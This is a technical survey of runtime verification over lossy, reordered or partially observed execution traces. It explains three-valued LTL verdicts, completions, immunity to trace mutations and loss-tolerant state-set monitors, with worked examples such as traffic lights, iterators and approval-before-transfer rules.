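# Runtime verification over lossy, sampled and partially observed execution traces

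## Traces, temporal requirements and what a partial record allows a monitor to conclude

Runtime verification checks a single run of a system against a precisely stated requirement. A monitor is a program that reads a record of what the system did and reports whether the requirement holds, either while the system runs or later from a stored log. Model checking, an older technique, explores every state that a model of the system can reach. Runtime verification covers only one run, but it needs no model and works on the real system. *Uncertainty in runtime verification* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023), a survey of work on unreliable records, lists applications to web services, vehicle emissions, video games and aerial drones.

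Most monitoring methods assume that the record is complete and that every event in it is exact. Real records are often incomplete or inexact because networks drop messages, sensors drift, and engineers switch off logging to save time. A monitor can still reach firm conclusions from such a record, but fewer of them, and which ones depends on what the missing parts might have contained.

### Events, requirements and monitors

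An event is one recorded step of a system, such as opening a file or reading a temperature, along with any data it carries. A trace is the sequence of events that one run produces. A traffic light's trace might begin green, yellow, red, green.

Requirements on traces usually take the form of formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL). Its building blocks are propositions, statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the light is red". The logic joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and adds operators for time. At step k of an infinite trace, these have the following meaning:

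- Next, X φ: φ holds at step k + 1. With X green, the light is green at the following step.
- Eventually, F φ: φ holds at step k or at some later step. With F green, the light is green sooner or later.
- Always, G φ: φ holds at step k and at every later step. With G ¬(red ∧ green), the light never shows red and green together.
- Until, φ U ψ: ψ holds at some step j ≥ k, and φ holds at every step from k to j − 1. With red U green, the light stays red until it turns green, and it does turn green.

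The operators can be combined, as in G (red → X green), which means that green comes immediately after every red. The "next" operator, X, is fragile because it depends on what counts as an event. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a requirement that red should follow green. The trace "green, pedestrian button pressed, red" can violate it even though nothing is wrong with the lights. An event missing from the record can cause the same kind of error as an extra one.

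A monitor for an LTL formula can be a finite automaton with a fixed set of states, a rule that gives the next state for each incoming event, and a verdict for each state. For G (red → X green), three states are enough. The verdict is unknown in s0 and s1, and false in s2. The automaton starts in s0 and moves to s1 when a red event arrives. If the next event is green, it returns to s0. Any other event takes it to s2, where it stays. The events green, red, green, red, yellow take it to s0, s1, s0, s1 and s2 in turn, so it reports the violation at the fifth event.

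In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) builds a monitor for any LTL formula from two automata that run side by side. One accepts exactly those records after which the requirement is certain to hold, and the other accepts exactly those after which it is certain to fail. If neither accepts, the monitor outputs "unknown".

### The unseen future and the unseen past

Sometimes the verdict is unknown only because the run is not over. The usual three-valued semantics for LTL covers this case by giving a finite trace the verdict true if all its infinite continuations satisfy the formula, false if none does, and unknown otherwise. A monitor for the traffic light requirement can report false but never true, because the next red may violate the requirement however long the light has behaved correctly. A monitor for F green can report true after one green event, but it can never report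 false, because green could still occur later. For G F green (the light turns green again and again, forever), the verdict is always unknown, since every finite trace has continuations that satisfy the formula and others that do not.

That reading assumes that the monitor has received everything up to the present. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) points out that it is therefore inadequate when messages about past events can be late or go missing. A monitor can learn about future events by waiting, but a gap in its record of the past is permanent unless a delayed message arrives or later events reveal what was missing.

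Both kinds of doubt can occur in one record. An example of Taleb and colleagues uses three possible events, a, b and c, and the requirement that b must immediately follow every a. The system produces

a b c a b a b b c a

If the fourth event is lost, the monitor receives a marker, χ, in its place: a b c χ b a b b c a. This loss does not affect the verdict. If the missing event was an a, the b after it satisfies the requirement; if it was b or c, the requirement did not apply to it. The verdict is still unknown, but only because the trace ends with an a whose successor has not arrived. If the second event is lost instead, the monitor receives a χ c a b a b b c a. The system has complied so far if χ was b, but it violated the requirement at that point if χ was a or c. Later events may reveal another violation, but the monitor cannot use them to determine whether this one occurred.

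### Completions, soundness and precision

One definition covers both situations. A completion of an observed trace is a full trace that could have produced it. Let L be the set of infinite traces that the system can generate, or simply all infinite traces if nobody has a model of the system. For an observed trace o, let C(o) be the set of traces in L with some finite beginning that the recording process could have turned into o. The verdict on a requirement φ is then

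- true, if every trace in C(o) satisfies φ;
- false, if no trace in C(o) satisfies φ;
- unknown, otherwise.

Bollig defines verdicts this way for an observer who sees only some of the propositions at each step. The same definition works for lost, swapped or blurred events, because only the set C(o) changes. With a perfect record and no model of the system, C(o) contains exactly the continuations of o, and the definition gives the ordinary three-valued verdicts. C(o) must not be empty, because "true" and "false" would then both apply vacuously. If no trace fits the record, some assumption about the system or the recording is wrong.

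A monitor is sound if its definite verdicts are correct for the real trace. Soundness alone is cheap, since a monitor that always answers unknown has it. A sound monitor is precise if it answers unknown only when completions really disagree. No sound monitor can do better than that. If two completions disagree, both could have led to the same observed trace, on which the monitor gives one answer; a definite answer would be wrong for one of the two. (Taleb and colleagues use the word "complete" for a stricter demand, that the monitor always reaches a conclusive verdict. With disagreeing completions a sound monitor cannot meet it.)

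A monitor must sometimes decline to give a verdict, even when it has a deadline. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* for violations that a monitor can detect only by combining events from at least two machines, when an adversary can block messages. Consider two runs, one in which all the events of such a violation happen but the adversary blocks the message about one of them, and another in which that one event never happens. At every moment, the monitor has received the same messages in both runs. If it must answer by a deadline, "no violation" is wrong for the first run and "violation" is wrong for the second. A monitor with only these two answers must therefore give up either soundness or its deadline. With a third answer available, it can report "unknown" or, given a statistical model of the system, a probability.

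Definite verdicts under the completion definition also stay the same as more information arrives. A new event, or a late message that fills a gap, can only remove traces from C(o), so if all the traces in the set satisfied the requirement before, the remaining ones still do. All of this holds only if the real trace is among the completions, which depends on a correct account of how the record can differ from the real trace.

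### Evaluating a formula piece by piece

Working out what all completions have in common can take a lot of computation. A gap of ten events, with three possible events at each step, can be filled in 59,049 ways. A method that needs less computation assigns true, false or unknown to each part of the formula at each step, without examining whole completions, and combines these values using fixed tables from the logician Stephen Kleene. The negation of unknown is unknown. An "or" is true if either side is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown. An "and" is false if either side is false, true if both are true, and otherwise unknown. "Eventually" then works as a long "or" over the steps of the trace, and "always" as a long "and".

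The method is sound because the tables yield a definite value only where every way of replacing the unknowns would yield that same value. For instance, "unknown or true" is true whether the unknown side turns out to be true or false. Basin and colleagues use such tables for a richer logic with time limits and data. They prove by induction over the structure of the formula that a definite value agrees with every full trace that fits the observation.

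Evaluating formulas with three-valued truth tables is not precise, however. Suppose that p is unobserved at some step. Then p and "not p" are both unknown, so the table makes "p or not p" unknown too, although it is true in every completion of the trace. This happens because the table combines the two unknown values as if they were independent, although both depend on p.

This also happens with formulas that are not trivially true and so might be worth monitoring. Suppose a lamp is on at step 1, unobserved at step 2 and off at step 3. The formula F (on ∧ X ¬on) requires that at some point the lamp is on and at the next step off. Every completion satisfies it, because if the lamp was on at step 2, it went off between steps 2 and 3, and if it was off at step 2, it went off between steps 1 and 2. Evaluating the formula piece by piece gives unknown instead. The conjunction is unknown at step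 1 because the lamp's next state is unknown, and at step 2 because its current state is unknown. It is false at step 3, and no later steps are available yet, so the whole formula is unknown.

So a piecewise monitor misses some verdicts that the record would support, but it never issues a wrong one. Basin and colleagues call their algorithms sound and complete, but they mean complete with respect to the three-valued semantics, which is a weaker property than precision in the sense above.

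### How records fall short

Taleb and colleagues sort unreliable records into eight cases by what the monitor can still tell about the original trace. The table follows their list but adds a separate row for imprecise timestamps, which they treat as a form of partly known content.

| Shortfall | What the monitor receives | What the completions allow |
|---|---|---|
| One event missing, place known | a b c χ b a b b c a | any event in place of χ |
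| Unknown number of events missing, place known | a b c ? a b b c a | any finite sequence in place of ? |
| Event corrupted, corruption detected | a marker, as for one missing event | any event in that place |
| Content known in part | a b c {b, c} b a b b c a | b or c in fourth place |
| Time known in part | an event at time τ ± δ | any time from τ − δ to τ + δ |
| Occurrence in doubt | a b ċ a b b c a | the trace with the first c or without it |
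| Order in doubt | a b (c ∥ a) b b c a | c before a, or a before c |
| Events missing, no sign of it | a b c a b b c a | no alternatives visible in the record |
| Events corrupted, no sign of it | an ordinary-looking trace | no alternatives visible in the record |

How much a shortfall matters also depends on the requirement. The gap in the second row could hide any number of events. This doesn't affect whether the record so far meets the requirement that an *a* must eventually follow every *c*, because an *a* appears after the gap and so follows any *c* inside it.

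The survey divides the causes into deliberate and accidental ones. Limits on overhead are deliberate, because monitoring slows a program down. In one scheme, the instrumentation of a media player may emit only a fixed number of events per time interval and writes χ for each event over the limit. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci, 2013) gives a similar case, the trace a b b c – b c, where the dash stands for any events that occurred while monitoring was off. Access control can also withhold events. If only doctors may read the diagnosis field of a medical log, a monitor without that right cannot check a requirement about the number of cancer patients. Anonymization is harder to classify because its techniques affect the data in different ways. Replacing an age with the range 30–40 leaves the content partly known, deleting the field leaves it missing, and adding random days to a date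 corrupts it.

The channel between system and monitor can corrupt a trace by accident. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) notes that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. Dropped telemetry from unmanned aircraft can also cause spurious readings. Sensors are imprecise too, so a reading of 20 ± 0.5 °C is not enough to determine whether the temperature exceeded 20 °C. Poor instrumentation is a less obvious cause. If a developer gives an important event the severity level "info" but the log keeps only warnings and errors, the event never reaches the monitor. The same message, "Error reading resource", may also be used for both disk and network failures, so that monitoring a requirement about disk failures produces false alarms.

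### Marked gaps and silent loss

The cause of a loss matters less to the monitor than whether the record marks it. The monitor can consider alternatives at a marked gap, but a trace with silent loss looks ordinary. If the second event in the earlier example disappears without a marker, the monitor receives a c a b …, and the automaton reports a violation that never happened. Silent loss can just as easily hide a real violation. A system that produced a c b broke the requirement, but if the c is lost, the record a b looks correct. In both cases the monitor has computed the completions as if the record were perfect, and the real trace is not among them. None of the methods that Taleb and colleagues survey addresses silent loss of events.

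One safeguard is to assume that events may be missing anywhere in the trace, but this enlarges C(o) and usually turns many verdicts into unknown. Ferguson and colleagues express such assumptions as formal relations between traces. The alternative is to make losses detectable and mark where they occurred. Checksums do this for corrupted events. For missing events, Kekatos and colleagues have each machine number its events consecutively. If event 7 has arrived and event 6 has not, then event 6 certainly happened, although it may be delayed rather than lost.

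Numbering events does not by itself catch the loss of the last events in a stream, because no higher number follows to reveal the gap. Kekatos and colleagues therefore have each machine periodically report the highest number it has used so far. They also prove that if a machine sends nothing during a time window, no sound monitor can rule out a violation to which that machine could have contributed an unseen event. In their fault experiments with a swarm of surveillance robots, a coordinator without these safeguards wrongly reported "no violation" three times, while the protocol with them never did. If the periodic messages themselves stop, the monitor cannot distinguish a machine that an attacker has cut off from one with nothing to report without an assumption about how late a message can be.

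## Which requirements can be monitored over an unreliable channel

Even when losses leave no mark in the record, an engineer may know what kinds of fault the channel can cause. Packets sent over the internet protocol UDP can arrive corrupted or in the wrong order, and a processor's debugging port can lose data during a burst of events because its bandwidth is limited. In *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021) consider an ordinary monitor, which processes the observed trace as if it were perfect. They ask for which requirements, and under which kinds of fault, its verdicts are still correct for the original trace. The answer depends only on the requirement and the kind of fault, so an engineer can work it out before the system runs.

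### Four kinds of fault

A trace mutation is a set of pairs (σ, σ′) of finite traces, where the channel may deliver σ′ in place of the original trace σ. Kauffman and colleagues define the four mutations listed below, where x and y are single events and α and β are finite traces, possibly empty.

- Loss: α x β becomes α β.
- Corruption: α x β becomes α y β.
- Stutter: α x β becomes α x x β.
- Out-of-order: α x y β becomes α y x β.

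A trace may also arrive unchanged. Repeating a mutation models several faults in one trace, and taking the union of two mutations models a channel with both kinds of fault.

Together, these faults can turn any non-empty trace into any other. To get from a b to c c c, for instance, one stutter produces a b b and three corruptions do the rest. Loss shortens a trace where necessary. Reordering adds nothing here, since two corruptions can imitate a swap. Kauffman and colleagues state the result as an equation about whole sets of traces, which Ferguson and colleagues show to be false as printed. They prove the claim that matters: some finite number of losses, corruptions and stutters leads from any non-empty trace to any other. (The number depends on the two traces, because each stutter adds only one event.)

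If a channel can cause all these faults any number of times, every non-empty trace could therefore be the original, so the record is useless. Monitoring can give useful results only if some of these kinds of fault cannot occur.

### Immunity and trustworthy verdicts

Let V(σ) be the ordinary three-valued verdict on a finite trace σ. A requirement is immune to a mutation if V(σ) = V(σ′) for every pair (σ, σ′) in the mutation, where σ is the original trace and σ′ is the observed one. A verdict v is trustworthy if V(σ′) = v implies V(σ) = v for every such pair, so that whenever the monitor reports v on the observed trace, v is also the right verdict on the original. A requirement is immune exactly when true, false and unknown are all trustworthy.

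For the two definite verdicts, this matches the earlier definition by completions. "True" is trustworthy if every completion satisfies the requirement whenever the ordinary monitor reports "true". A trustworthy "unknown" means that the monitor would not have reached a definite verdict over a reliable channel either.

Kauffman and colleagues call a requirement monitorable over an unreliable channel only if it is immune to the channel's faults and monitorable over a perfect channel. The second condition excludes requirements such as G F a, which is immune to every fault but not worth monitoring, because its verdict is always unknown.

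This definition uses three verdicts because dividing "unknown" further can make an otherwise immune requirement vulnerable to reordering. Some monitors divide it into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether something is still outstanding. Take the requirement that either b occurs at some point, or every step with a is eventually followed by one without it. If b has not occurred and a step with a is followed by one without it, the verdict is "presumably true". Swapping the two steps changes it to "presumably false", so the requirement is vulnerable to reordering. With three verdicts it is immune, because the only definite verdict possible is "true", which the monitor reports as soon as it receives a b, and no swap affects that.

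### Why one fault is as bad as many

A requirement is immune to any number of faults of a given kind if and only if it is immune to one. To see why, suppose that it is immune to one fault and that k faults turn σ into σ′. Then there is a chain of traces

σ = σ₀, σ₁, …, σₖ = σ′

in which each trace differs from the one before by a single fault. Immunity to one fault gives V(σ₀) = V(σ₁), V(σ₁) = V(σ₂) and so on, hence V(σ) = V(σ′). The converse is immediate, because a channel that can cause k faults can also cause just one. The same chain, followed backwards from σ′ to σ, proves the corresponding result for a trustworthy verdict.

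The proof works because the definition covers all finite traces, including every intermediate trace in the chain. The proof can fail for a system that produces only some traces. If every complete run contains exactly two alarms, its record still contains at least one alarm after one event is lost, but may contain none after two are lost.

The theorem also shows that, under corruption, a monitor can give a trustworthy verdict only if every infinite trace satisfies the requirement or every one violates it. Suppose "true" is trustworthy for some requirement, and a monitor can report it on some trace of length n. Enough corruptions can turn any other trace of length n into that one, so "true" must be the correct verdict on all of them. Every infinite trace therefore satisfies the requirement. By the same argument, if a monitor can report a trustworthy "false", every infinite trace violates the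 requirement.

### Checking immunity on an automaton

Because one fault is enough to test, a program can decide immunity on the monitor's automaton. The procedure of Kauffman and colleagues adapts a classic algorithm for testing whether two automata are equivalent:

1. Start from each reachable state and run the automaton on the shortest pairs in the mutation. For loss, these are a single event and nothing; for reordering, they are x y and y x. Put the two states reached into one group.
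2. For each pair of grouped states and each possible next event, group the two successor states as well. Merge groups that share a state.
3. When the groups stop changing, check whether any of them contains states with different verdicts. If one does, the requirement is not immune.

The monitor for G (red → X green) from the previous section shows why the second step is necessary. Suppose the monitor has just received a red and is in s1. If the system then sends green and the channel drops it, the monitor stays in s1 instead of moving to s0. The procedure therefore groups s0 with s1, which causes no conflict yet because both verdicts are unknown. But if yellow comes next, the automaton stays in s0 from s0 and moves to s2 from s1. The procedure must then group s0, whose verdict is unknown, with s2, whose verdict is false, so the requirement is not immune to loss. In this example, the system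 sends red, green, yellow, which complies with the requirement, but the monitor receives only red, yellow, which violates it.

The shortest affected trace has one event for loss, corruption and stutter, and two for reordering. For these mutations, the running time is nearly linear in the number of states and at most roughly quadratic in the number of event types. It grows exponentially with the length of the shortest affected trace, so a custom mutation should not require long ones. Building the automaton takes far more resources, and Kauffman and colleagues put the worst case at doubly exponential memory. However, it is built only once, before monitoring starts, and the monitor needs it anyway. The procedure covers every LTL requirement but tests only immunity. Kauffman and colleagues leave testing single verdicts under custom mutations to future work.

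### Four requirements worked by hand

For simple requirements, no program is needed. Each entry in the table below lists the verdicts that remain trustworthy, and "all" means the requirement is immune.

| Requirement | Loss | Corruption | Stutter | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually a | true | none | all | all |
| Always a | false | none | all | all |
| No b before a | none | none | all | unknown |
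| Green directly after every red | none | none | unknown | none |

The verdict on "eventually a" depends only on whether the trace contains an a, so repeating or reordering events does not change the final verdict. Loss can remove an a but cannot create one, so a "true" verdict is trustworthy but an "unknown" verdict is not. Reordering can still delay the verdict. If the system sends a then c but the monitor receives c then a, the monitor reports "true" one event later. Kauffman and colleagues disregard this delay.

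Over a lossy channel, a monitor for "always a" is reliable when it reports a violation. Its verdict becomes false when any event other than a arrives, and loss cannot create such an event. The monitor reports "unknown" until it receives a violation, so this verdict does not rule out a violation that the channel dropped.

For "no b before a", the first a or b to arrive decides the verdict. If the system sends b then a and the channel drops the b, the monitor reports "true" although the system broke the rule. If the system sends a then b and the channel drops the a, the monitor reports "false" although the system complied. Swapping the two events causes the same errors. The verdict "unknown" remains correct under reordering, because a reordered trace with neither a nor b must come from an original with neither. Kauffman and colleagues' theorem that no verdict remains correct under reordering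 for requirements of this kind is therefore too strong.

The traffic light requirement cannot be monitored reliably even under stutter, which can turn "red, green" into "red, red, green" and cause a false alarm. Stutter cannot hide a violation, however, so a verdict of "unknown" can still be trusted. The false alarm is possible because the requirement uses the operator X ("next"). Stutter does not affect any LTL requirement that can be written without X.

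To find out how often such cases arise in practice, Kauffman and colleagues classify the requirements in a survey by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett. Of the requirements that apply to a whole run, 37.2% follow patterns such as "always a", "never a" and "eventually a". These are immune to stutter and reordering, and each has a definite verdict that can be trusted even when events are lost. Most of the rest require one event to precede another, as in the third row of the table, or one event to eventually follow another. A three-valued monitor never reaches a definite verdict on the latter, even over a perfect channel.

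### When the worst case is too pessimistic

Rules of the form "approval before action" belong in the third row of the table, with a as the approval and b as the action. Suppose a company monitors whether a manager approves a transfer before the bank makes it. If the transfer appears first in the record, the monitor can't reliably report a violation, because the channel may have dropped an earlier approval. It can't reliably report compliance when the approval appears first either, because the channel may have dropped an earlier, unauthorized transfer.

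But this assumes that the channel can lose any event. Many protocols guarantee delivery of some messages and not of others, and Kauffman and colleagues suggest describing such a protocol by a custom mutation that removes only the unprotected events. Assume that the channel preserves the order of events:

- If approvals always arrive but transfers may not, "false" becomes trustworthy. A transfer that arrives before any approval really did come first, because no approval can be missing from the record.
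- If transfers always arrive but approvals may not, "true" becomes trustworthy. When the first approval arrives, no earlier transfer can be missing.
- If both always arrive, the requirement is immune, however many other events the channel drops.

Which messages to protect therefore depends on which verdict has to be reliable. An auditor needs a record of every approval to prove violations and of every transfer to certify compliance.

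The definition is also conservative about the system, since it treats every sequence of events as a possible original trace. A model of the system can rule out some of these sequences and so make more verdicts trustworthy.

Knowing the maximum number of faults does not make a vulnerable requirement immune, because a single fault can still cause a wrong verdict. However, the monitor can use that maximum to check a stricter condition. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if the channel has corrupted at most l events, then k + l sightings of an event guarantee at least k real occurrences, and that no weaker condition on the record would be sufficient. For example, with at most two corruptions, three recorded alarms guarantee at least one real alarm. Conversely, fewer than k sightings guarantee fewer than k + l real occurrences.

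### One language for competing definitions

The counting result comes from EDMon, a logic that Ferguson and colleagues designed to express and compare statements about noisy monitoring. An EDMon formula is true or false at a pair (s, σ), where s is the finite part of the trace that the system has sent so far and σ is the infinite rest. LTL formulas describe the whole trace, as usual. Further operators describe what the part already sent settles, what may come next and what the channel can do:

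- D A ("determined"): A holds for every possible continuation of s.
- P A ("possible"): A holds for at least one continuation of s.
- ⟨obs*⟩ A: A holds after the system has sent some number of further events, possibly none.
- [μ] A: A holds for every trace that the mutation μ can produce from s.
- [μ⁻] A: A holds for every trace from which μ could have produced s.

For a requirement A, the verdict "true" corresponds to D A, "false" to D ¬A, and "unknown" to P A ∧ P ¬A. The verdict "true" is trustworthy under μ exactly when D A → [μ⁻] D A is valid, meaning that it holds at every pair. Immunity means that four such implications are valid, one for each combination of A or ¬A with μ or μ⁻.

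The logic also clarifies the literature's several definitions of monitorability over a perfect channel. The formula P ⟨obs*⟩ (D A ∨ D ¬A) means that the run could still continue in a way that leads to a definite verdict. One definition requires the formula to hold after a particular trace s, and is used to decide whether further monitoring is worthwhile. Classical monitorability requires it to hold after every s, and weak monitorability after at least one. The requirement a ∧ G F a (the first event is a, and a keeps recurring forever) is weakly but not classically monitorable. The monitor reports a violation at once if the first event is not a, but can never reach a definite verdict if it is.

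Writing the definitions in one language exposed several errors in the earlier work, including the faulty theorem about combined faults. Kauffman and colleagues had also claimed that a "true" verdict is trustworthy under loss only for requirements they call tolerant, meaning that inserting events can never turn a satisfying trace into a violating one. Ferguson and colleagues give "always a" as a counterexample. It is not tolerant, but its monitor never reports "true", so that verdict is trivially trustworthy. The converse does hold, so "true" is trustworthy under loss for every tolerant requirement.

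EDMon can also combine evidence from two channels. Suppose one channel may swap two neighbouring events, the other may corrupt one event, and both deliver a b c. The original cannot have begun b a c, because the second channel would have needed two corruptions to turn that into a b c. The first two events are therefore certain, but the third is not, because the first channel may have swapped it with a later event and the second may have corrupted it.

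The formula [μ⁻] D A holds exactly when all completions satisfy the requirement, so it is the ideal condition for a monitor to check. But existing monitoring tools cannot process EDMon formulas, and the formula does not provide a way to check it. Someone must first find an equivalent LTL formula, as Ferguson and colleagues do for counting under corruption. They do not yet have a general method for finding one, and they have not analyzed how much computation reasoning in EDMon requires.

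### Hidden steps that a monitor can detect but not count

Sometimes a monitor learns that something happened but not what. For example, the sound of a motor may reveal that a machine is working but not how many operations it has performed. *Monitoring for Silent Actions* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2017) studies this case. A silent action, written τ, is a step whose nature the system does not disclose. The monitor receives either each τ separately or a single event, written σ, that stands for one or more of them. Visible events always arrive correctly.

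In one example, a server receives a request and sends an answer. One version answers immediately. Another first copies the request and tries to upload the copy until it succeeds, all in silent steps. If the requirement forbids any silent step between a request and its answer, a monitor that receives "request, σ, answer" can report a violation, because σ stands for at least one silent step. If the instrumentation removed silent steps altogether, both versions would produce "request, answer", and no monitor could distinguish them.

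A requirement that depends on the exact number of hidden steps can be impossible to monitor reliably. For example, a rule might forbid event a after exactly one silent step from the start. A system that performs τ τ a complies, and one that performs τ a does not. Both can reach the monitor as σ a, so a reliable monitor would have to both reject this trace and not reject it.

Aceto and colleagues identify the largest class of requirements whose violations a monitor can reliably detect under these conditions. The class includes rules about visible events, rules that forbid silent steps entirely, and rules about what may happen after one or more silent steps followed by a particular visible event. It also includes combinations and repetitions of these rules, but none can depend on the number of silent steps in a row. This limit assumes that the instrumentation may merge any run of consecutive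 silent steps into one symbol. If the instrumentation always reports some of those steps individually, a monitor may be able to check more requirements.

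## Monitoring when the gaps in a trace are known

When a trace marks where events are missing, a monitor can account for everything that could have happened there without enumerating every possible complete trace. An automaton's past affects its later verdicts only through its current state, so two ways of filling a gap that reach the same state lead to the same later verdicts.

### Carrying a set of states

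The basic method replaces the monitor's single current state with the set S of all states it could be in. Let δ(q, x) be the state that follows state q when event x arrives. The monitor then works as follows:

1. Start with a set that contains only the initial state.
2. When an event x arrives, replace each state q in S with δ(q, x).
3. When a marker χ for one lost event arrives, replace each q in S with the states δ(q, x) for every event x that could have occurred.
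4. If all states in S have the same verdict, report it. Otherwise, report "unknown".

Take the requirement that b must immediately follow every a, in a system with the events a, b and c. The automaton has the same shape as the one for the traffic light. It is in s0 when nothing is outstanding, in s1 directly after an a, and in s2 after a violation. On the record a b c χ b, the set develops like this:

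| Received | Possible states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| a | s1 | unknown |
| b | s0 | unknown |
| c | s0 | unknown |
| χ | s0, s1 | unknown |
| b | s0 | unknown |

The set of possible states grows from {s0} to {s0, s1} at χ because the lost event may have been an a, which leads to s1, or a b or c, which leaves the automaton in s0. The next b leads to s0 from both states, so the set shrinks back to {s0}.

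The record a χ c gives a different result. The monitor is in s1 when the gap occurs, so the set becomes {s0, s2}, because a lost b would have met the requirement and a lost a or c would have violated it. The c that follows leaves the set unchanged. No event leads out of s2, so the two branches can merge only if the s0 branch also reaches s2, which cannot happen while the system complies. If the system next produces a and then c, the s0 branch does reach s2, and the monitor correctly reports "false" whatever happened in the gap.

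A monitor has recovered from a gap when its set of possible states contains a single state again. A monitor with the full trace would be in that same state, so the gap no longer affects the verdicts. Recovery took one event in the first record, but in the second the monitor can recover only by reaching a violation.

The method is sound, and it is also precise if every way of filling the gap could really have happened. The set then contains exactly the states that the possible fillings lead to, so if those states give different verdicts, the verdict depends on what happened in the gap. The method also avoids the weakness of evaluating a formula piece by piece. In the earlier example of a lamp that is on, then unobserved, then off, the piecewise method could not establish that the lamp went off at some point. A monitor that tracks a set of states allows for both possibilities after the gap,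 that the lamp has already gone off and that it is still on. The final "off" makes the requirement true in both cases.

The set also stays small however many ways there are to fill a gap. Here it can contain at most three states, because the automaton has only three.

### Gaps of unknown length

If a marker shows only that some events are missing, the monitor must add to S every state it could reach from S through any finite sequence of events. In the example, such a gap turns {s0} into {s0, s1, s2}. A violation may have occurred inside the gap, so the monitor cannot return to {s0} and can report "false" only after a later, certain violation.

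Counting the lost events can therefore preserve a lot of information. A violation of this requirement takes two events, so a gap that begins in s0 can contain a whole violation only if it includes at least two events. The effect of a gap also depends on the requirement. For "eventually a", an a may or may not have occurred during a gap of any length, and the next recorded a settles the verdict as "true".

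A monitor can still produce useful results when one gap leaves the overall verdict permanently in doubt. Taleb and colleagues describe recurrent monitoring, a method by Kallwies and others that checks the requirement separately from each position in the trace. With this method, the record a χ c leaves doubt only about the a and the lost event χ, which may also have been an a. The monitor can still give a definite answer for any later a.

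### Loss models and optimal monitors

Records can lose information in ways other than dropping whole events. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) extends the state-set method to a general class of losses. It models loss as a relation R between sequences of original events and single symbols in the record. For a recorded symbol γ, the set R⁻¹(γ) contains every sequence that γ may stand for. When γ arrives, the monitor replaces each possible state with all the states those sequences lead to.

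The main example is a rule for Java programs that step through a collection using an iterator. After the program creates the iterator (c), it may not update the collection (u) and then fetch the next element (n). In the record c 2 u n, the 2 stands for two lost events, each a u or an n. By the end of the gap, there may have been no update, an update but no later fetch, or a violation. The recorded u and n complete a violation in the first two cases, so the monitor reports one either way. In the record c n n 1 n, the lost event may have been an update, which would make the final fetch a violation, or another fetch, so the verdict remains unknown.

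The same construction covers several kinds of loss:

- **Counts by event type.** The record contains the number of lost events of each type but not their order. If it shows that both lost events were fetches, the monitor can rule out an update during the gap, which it could not do from the number 2 alone.
- **Unmarked loss of certain types.** The engineer specifies which types of event can disappear without a marker. Before processing each recorded event, the monitor adds the states it could have reached through such losses. For the rule that b must immediately follow a, the record a c is inconclusive if b events can disappear. If only c events can disappear, it still proves a violation.
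- **Lost identity.** The record contains a fetch but not which of two iterators the program used. If the program updated the collection after creating both, a fetch through either is a violation. If it created one before the update and one after, only a fetch through the older one is.

Kushwaha and colleagues prove that their monitor reports a violation exactly when every completion of the trace contains one, so no monitor that avoids false alarms can report more violations. They call the absence of false alarms "completeness", but this report calls it soundness. They also describe a monitor that raises an alarm as soon as any possible state is a violation. It never misses a violation that the loss model allows for, but some of its alarms are false. An auditor could use it to select runs for closer inspection.

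A program can compute all the sets in advance and make them the states of a new automaton, so that the monitor needs only one table lookup per recorded symbol. If the original automaton has n states, including the violation state, the new one can have up to 2ⁿ⁻¹. The exponent is n − 1 because adding the violation state to a set that also contains other states never affects when the monitor reports a violation. Each of the 26 requirements in the experiments had at most five states, so the limit was 16. For larger automata, the program can keep only some of the sets and replace each of the others with a larger set that contains it. This causes no false alarms, but the monitor may miss violations that the full version would report.

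The experiments used rules for Java libraries and randomly generated traces. At each step, the simulation switched off monitoring with a fixed probability and skipped a random number of events, recording only how many it skipped. The figures below are for traces of five to ten events.

| Setting | Probability of switching off | Mean length of a gap before rounding up | Violating traces detected, by requirement |
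|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 0.1 | 3 events | 60–95% |
| Highest loss | 0.3 | 6 events | 15–71% |

The monitors raised no false alarms in the experiments. On average, they processed 84.9% of events in the lowest-loss setting and 54.2% in the highest. In the highest-loss setting, they still detected at least 40% of the violating traces for 17 of the 26 requirements.

These detection rates may be too high for real programs. The simulation made all events equally likely, so most of the random traces broke the rules. One trace could contain several violations, and the monitor had to detect only one of them. If a working program breaks a rule only once, a badly placed gap can hide the violation. The simulation also never dropped the events that create an object such as an iterator, and a monitor would not start without them.

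### Events that reset the monitor

A simpler approach is to stop tracking the possible states during a gap and wait for an event that makes the earlier state irrelevant. Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister (2017), in *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces*, present an algorithm that checks whether a requirement allows this and, if so, builds the monitor. They assume that the loss is temporary and marked in the trace.

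The monitor uses the finer verdicts "presumably true" and "presumably false". *RitHM* (Joshi, 2015), the thesis that preceded the paper, gives the example of the requirement that b eventually follow every a. The verdicts show whether an a has yet to be followed by a b. An a moves the monitor to "presumably false" from either state, a b moves it to "presumably true", and a c leaves its state unchanged.

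So a and b reset the monitor, but c does not. The loss-tolerant version has one extra state, with the verdict "?", which it enters when it reads χ. On the record a χ c b, its verdicts are "presumably false", "?", "?" and "presumably true".

As Taleb and colleagues describe it, the algorithm searches for events like these and for a group of states that the monitor cannot leave during a loss. Within this group, each resetting event must lead to the same next state from every state. This test excludes some requirements for which a monitor that tracks sets of possible states can recover. For example, it excludes the rule that b must immediately follow a, because lost events can lead to the permanent violation state. In the record a b c χ b, however, the gap could not have led there, and the next event left only one possible state.

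Joshi and colleagues also introduce a condition called monotonicity, which requires that the monitor's verdicts stay the same if the lost events are later recovered. In the record a χ b, for instance, the final verdict is "presumably true" whichever event χ was. New events at the end of the trace can still change the verdict, and another a would make it "presumably false" again. Definite verdicts based on sets of states also stay the same when lost events are recovered.

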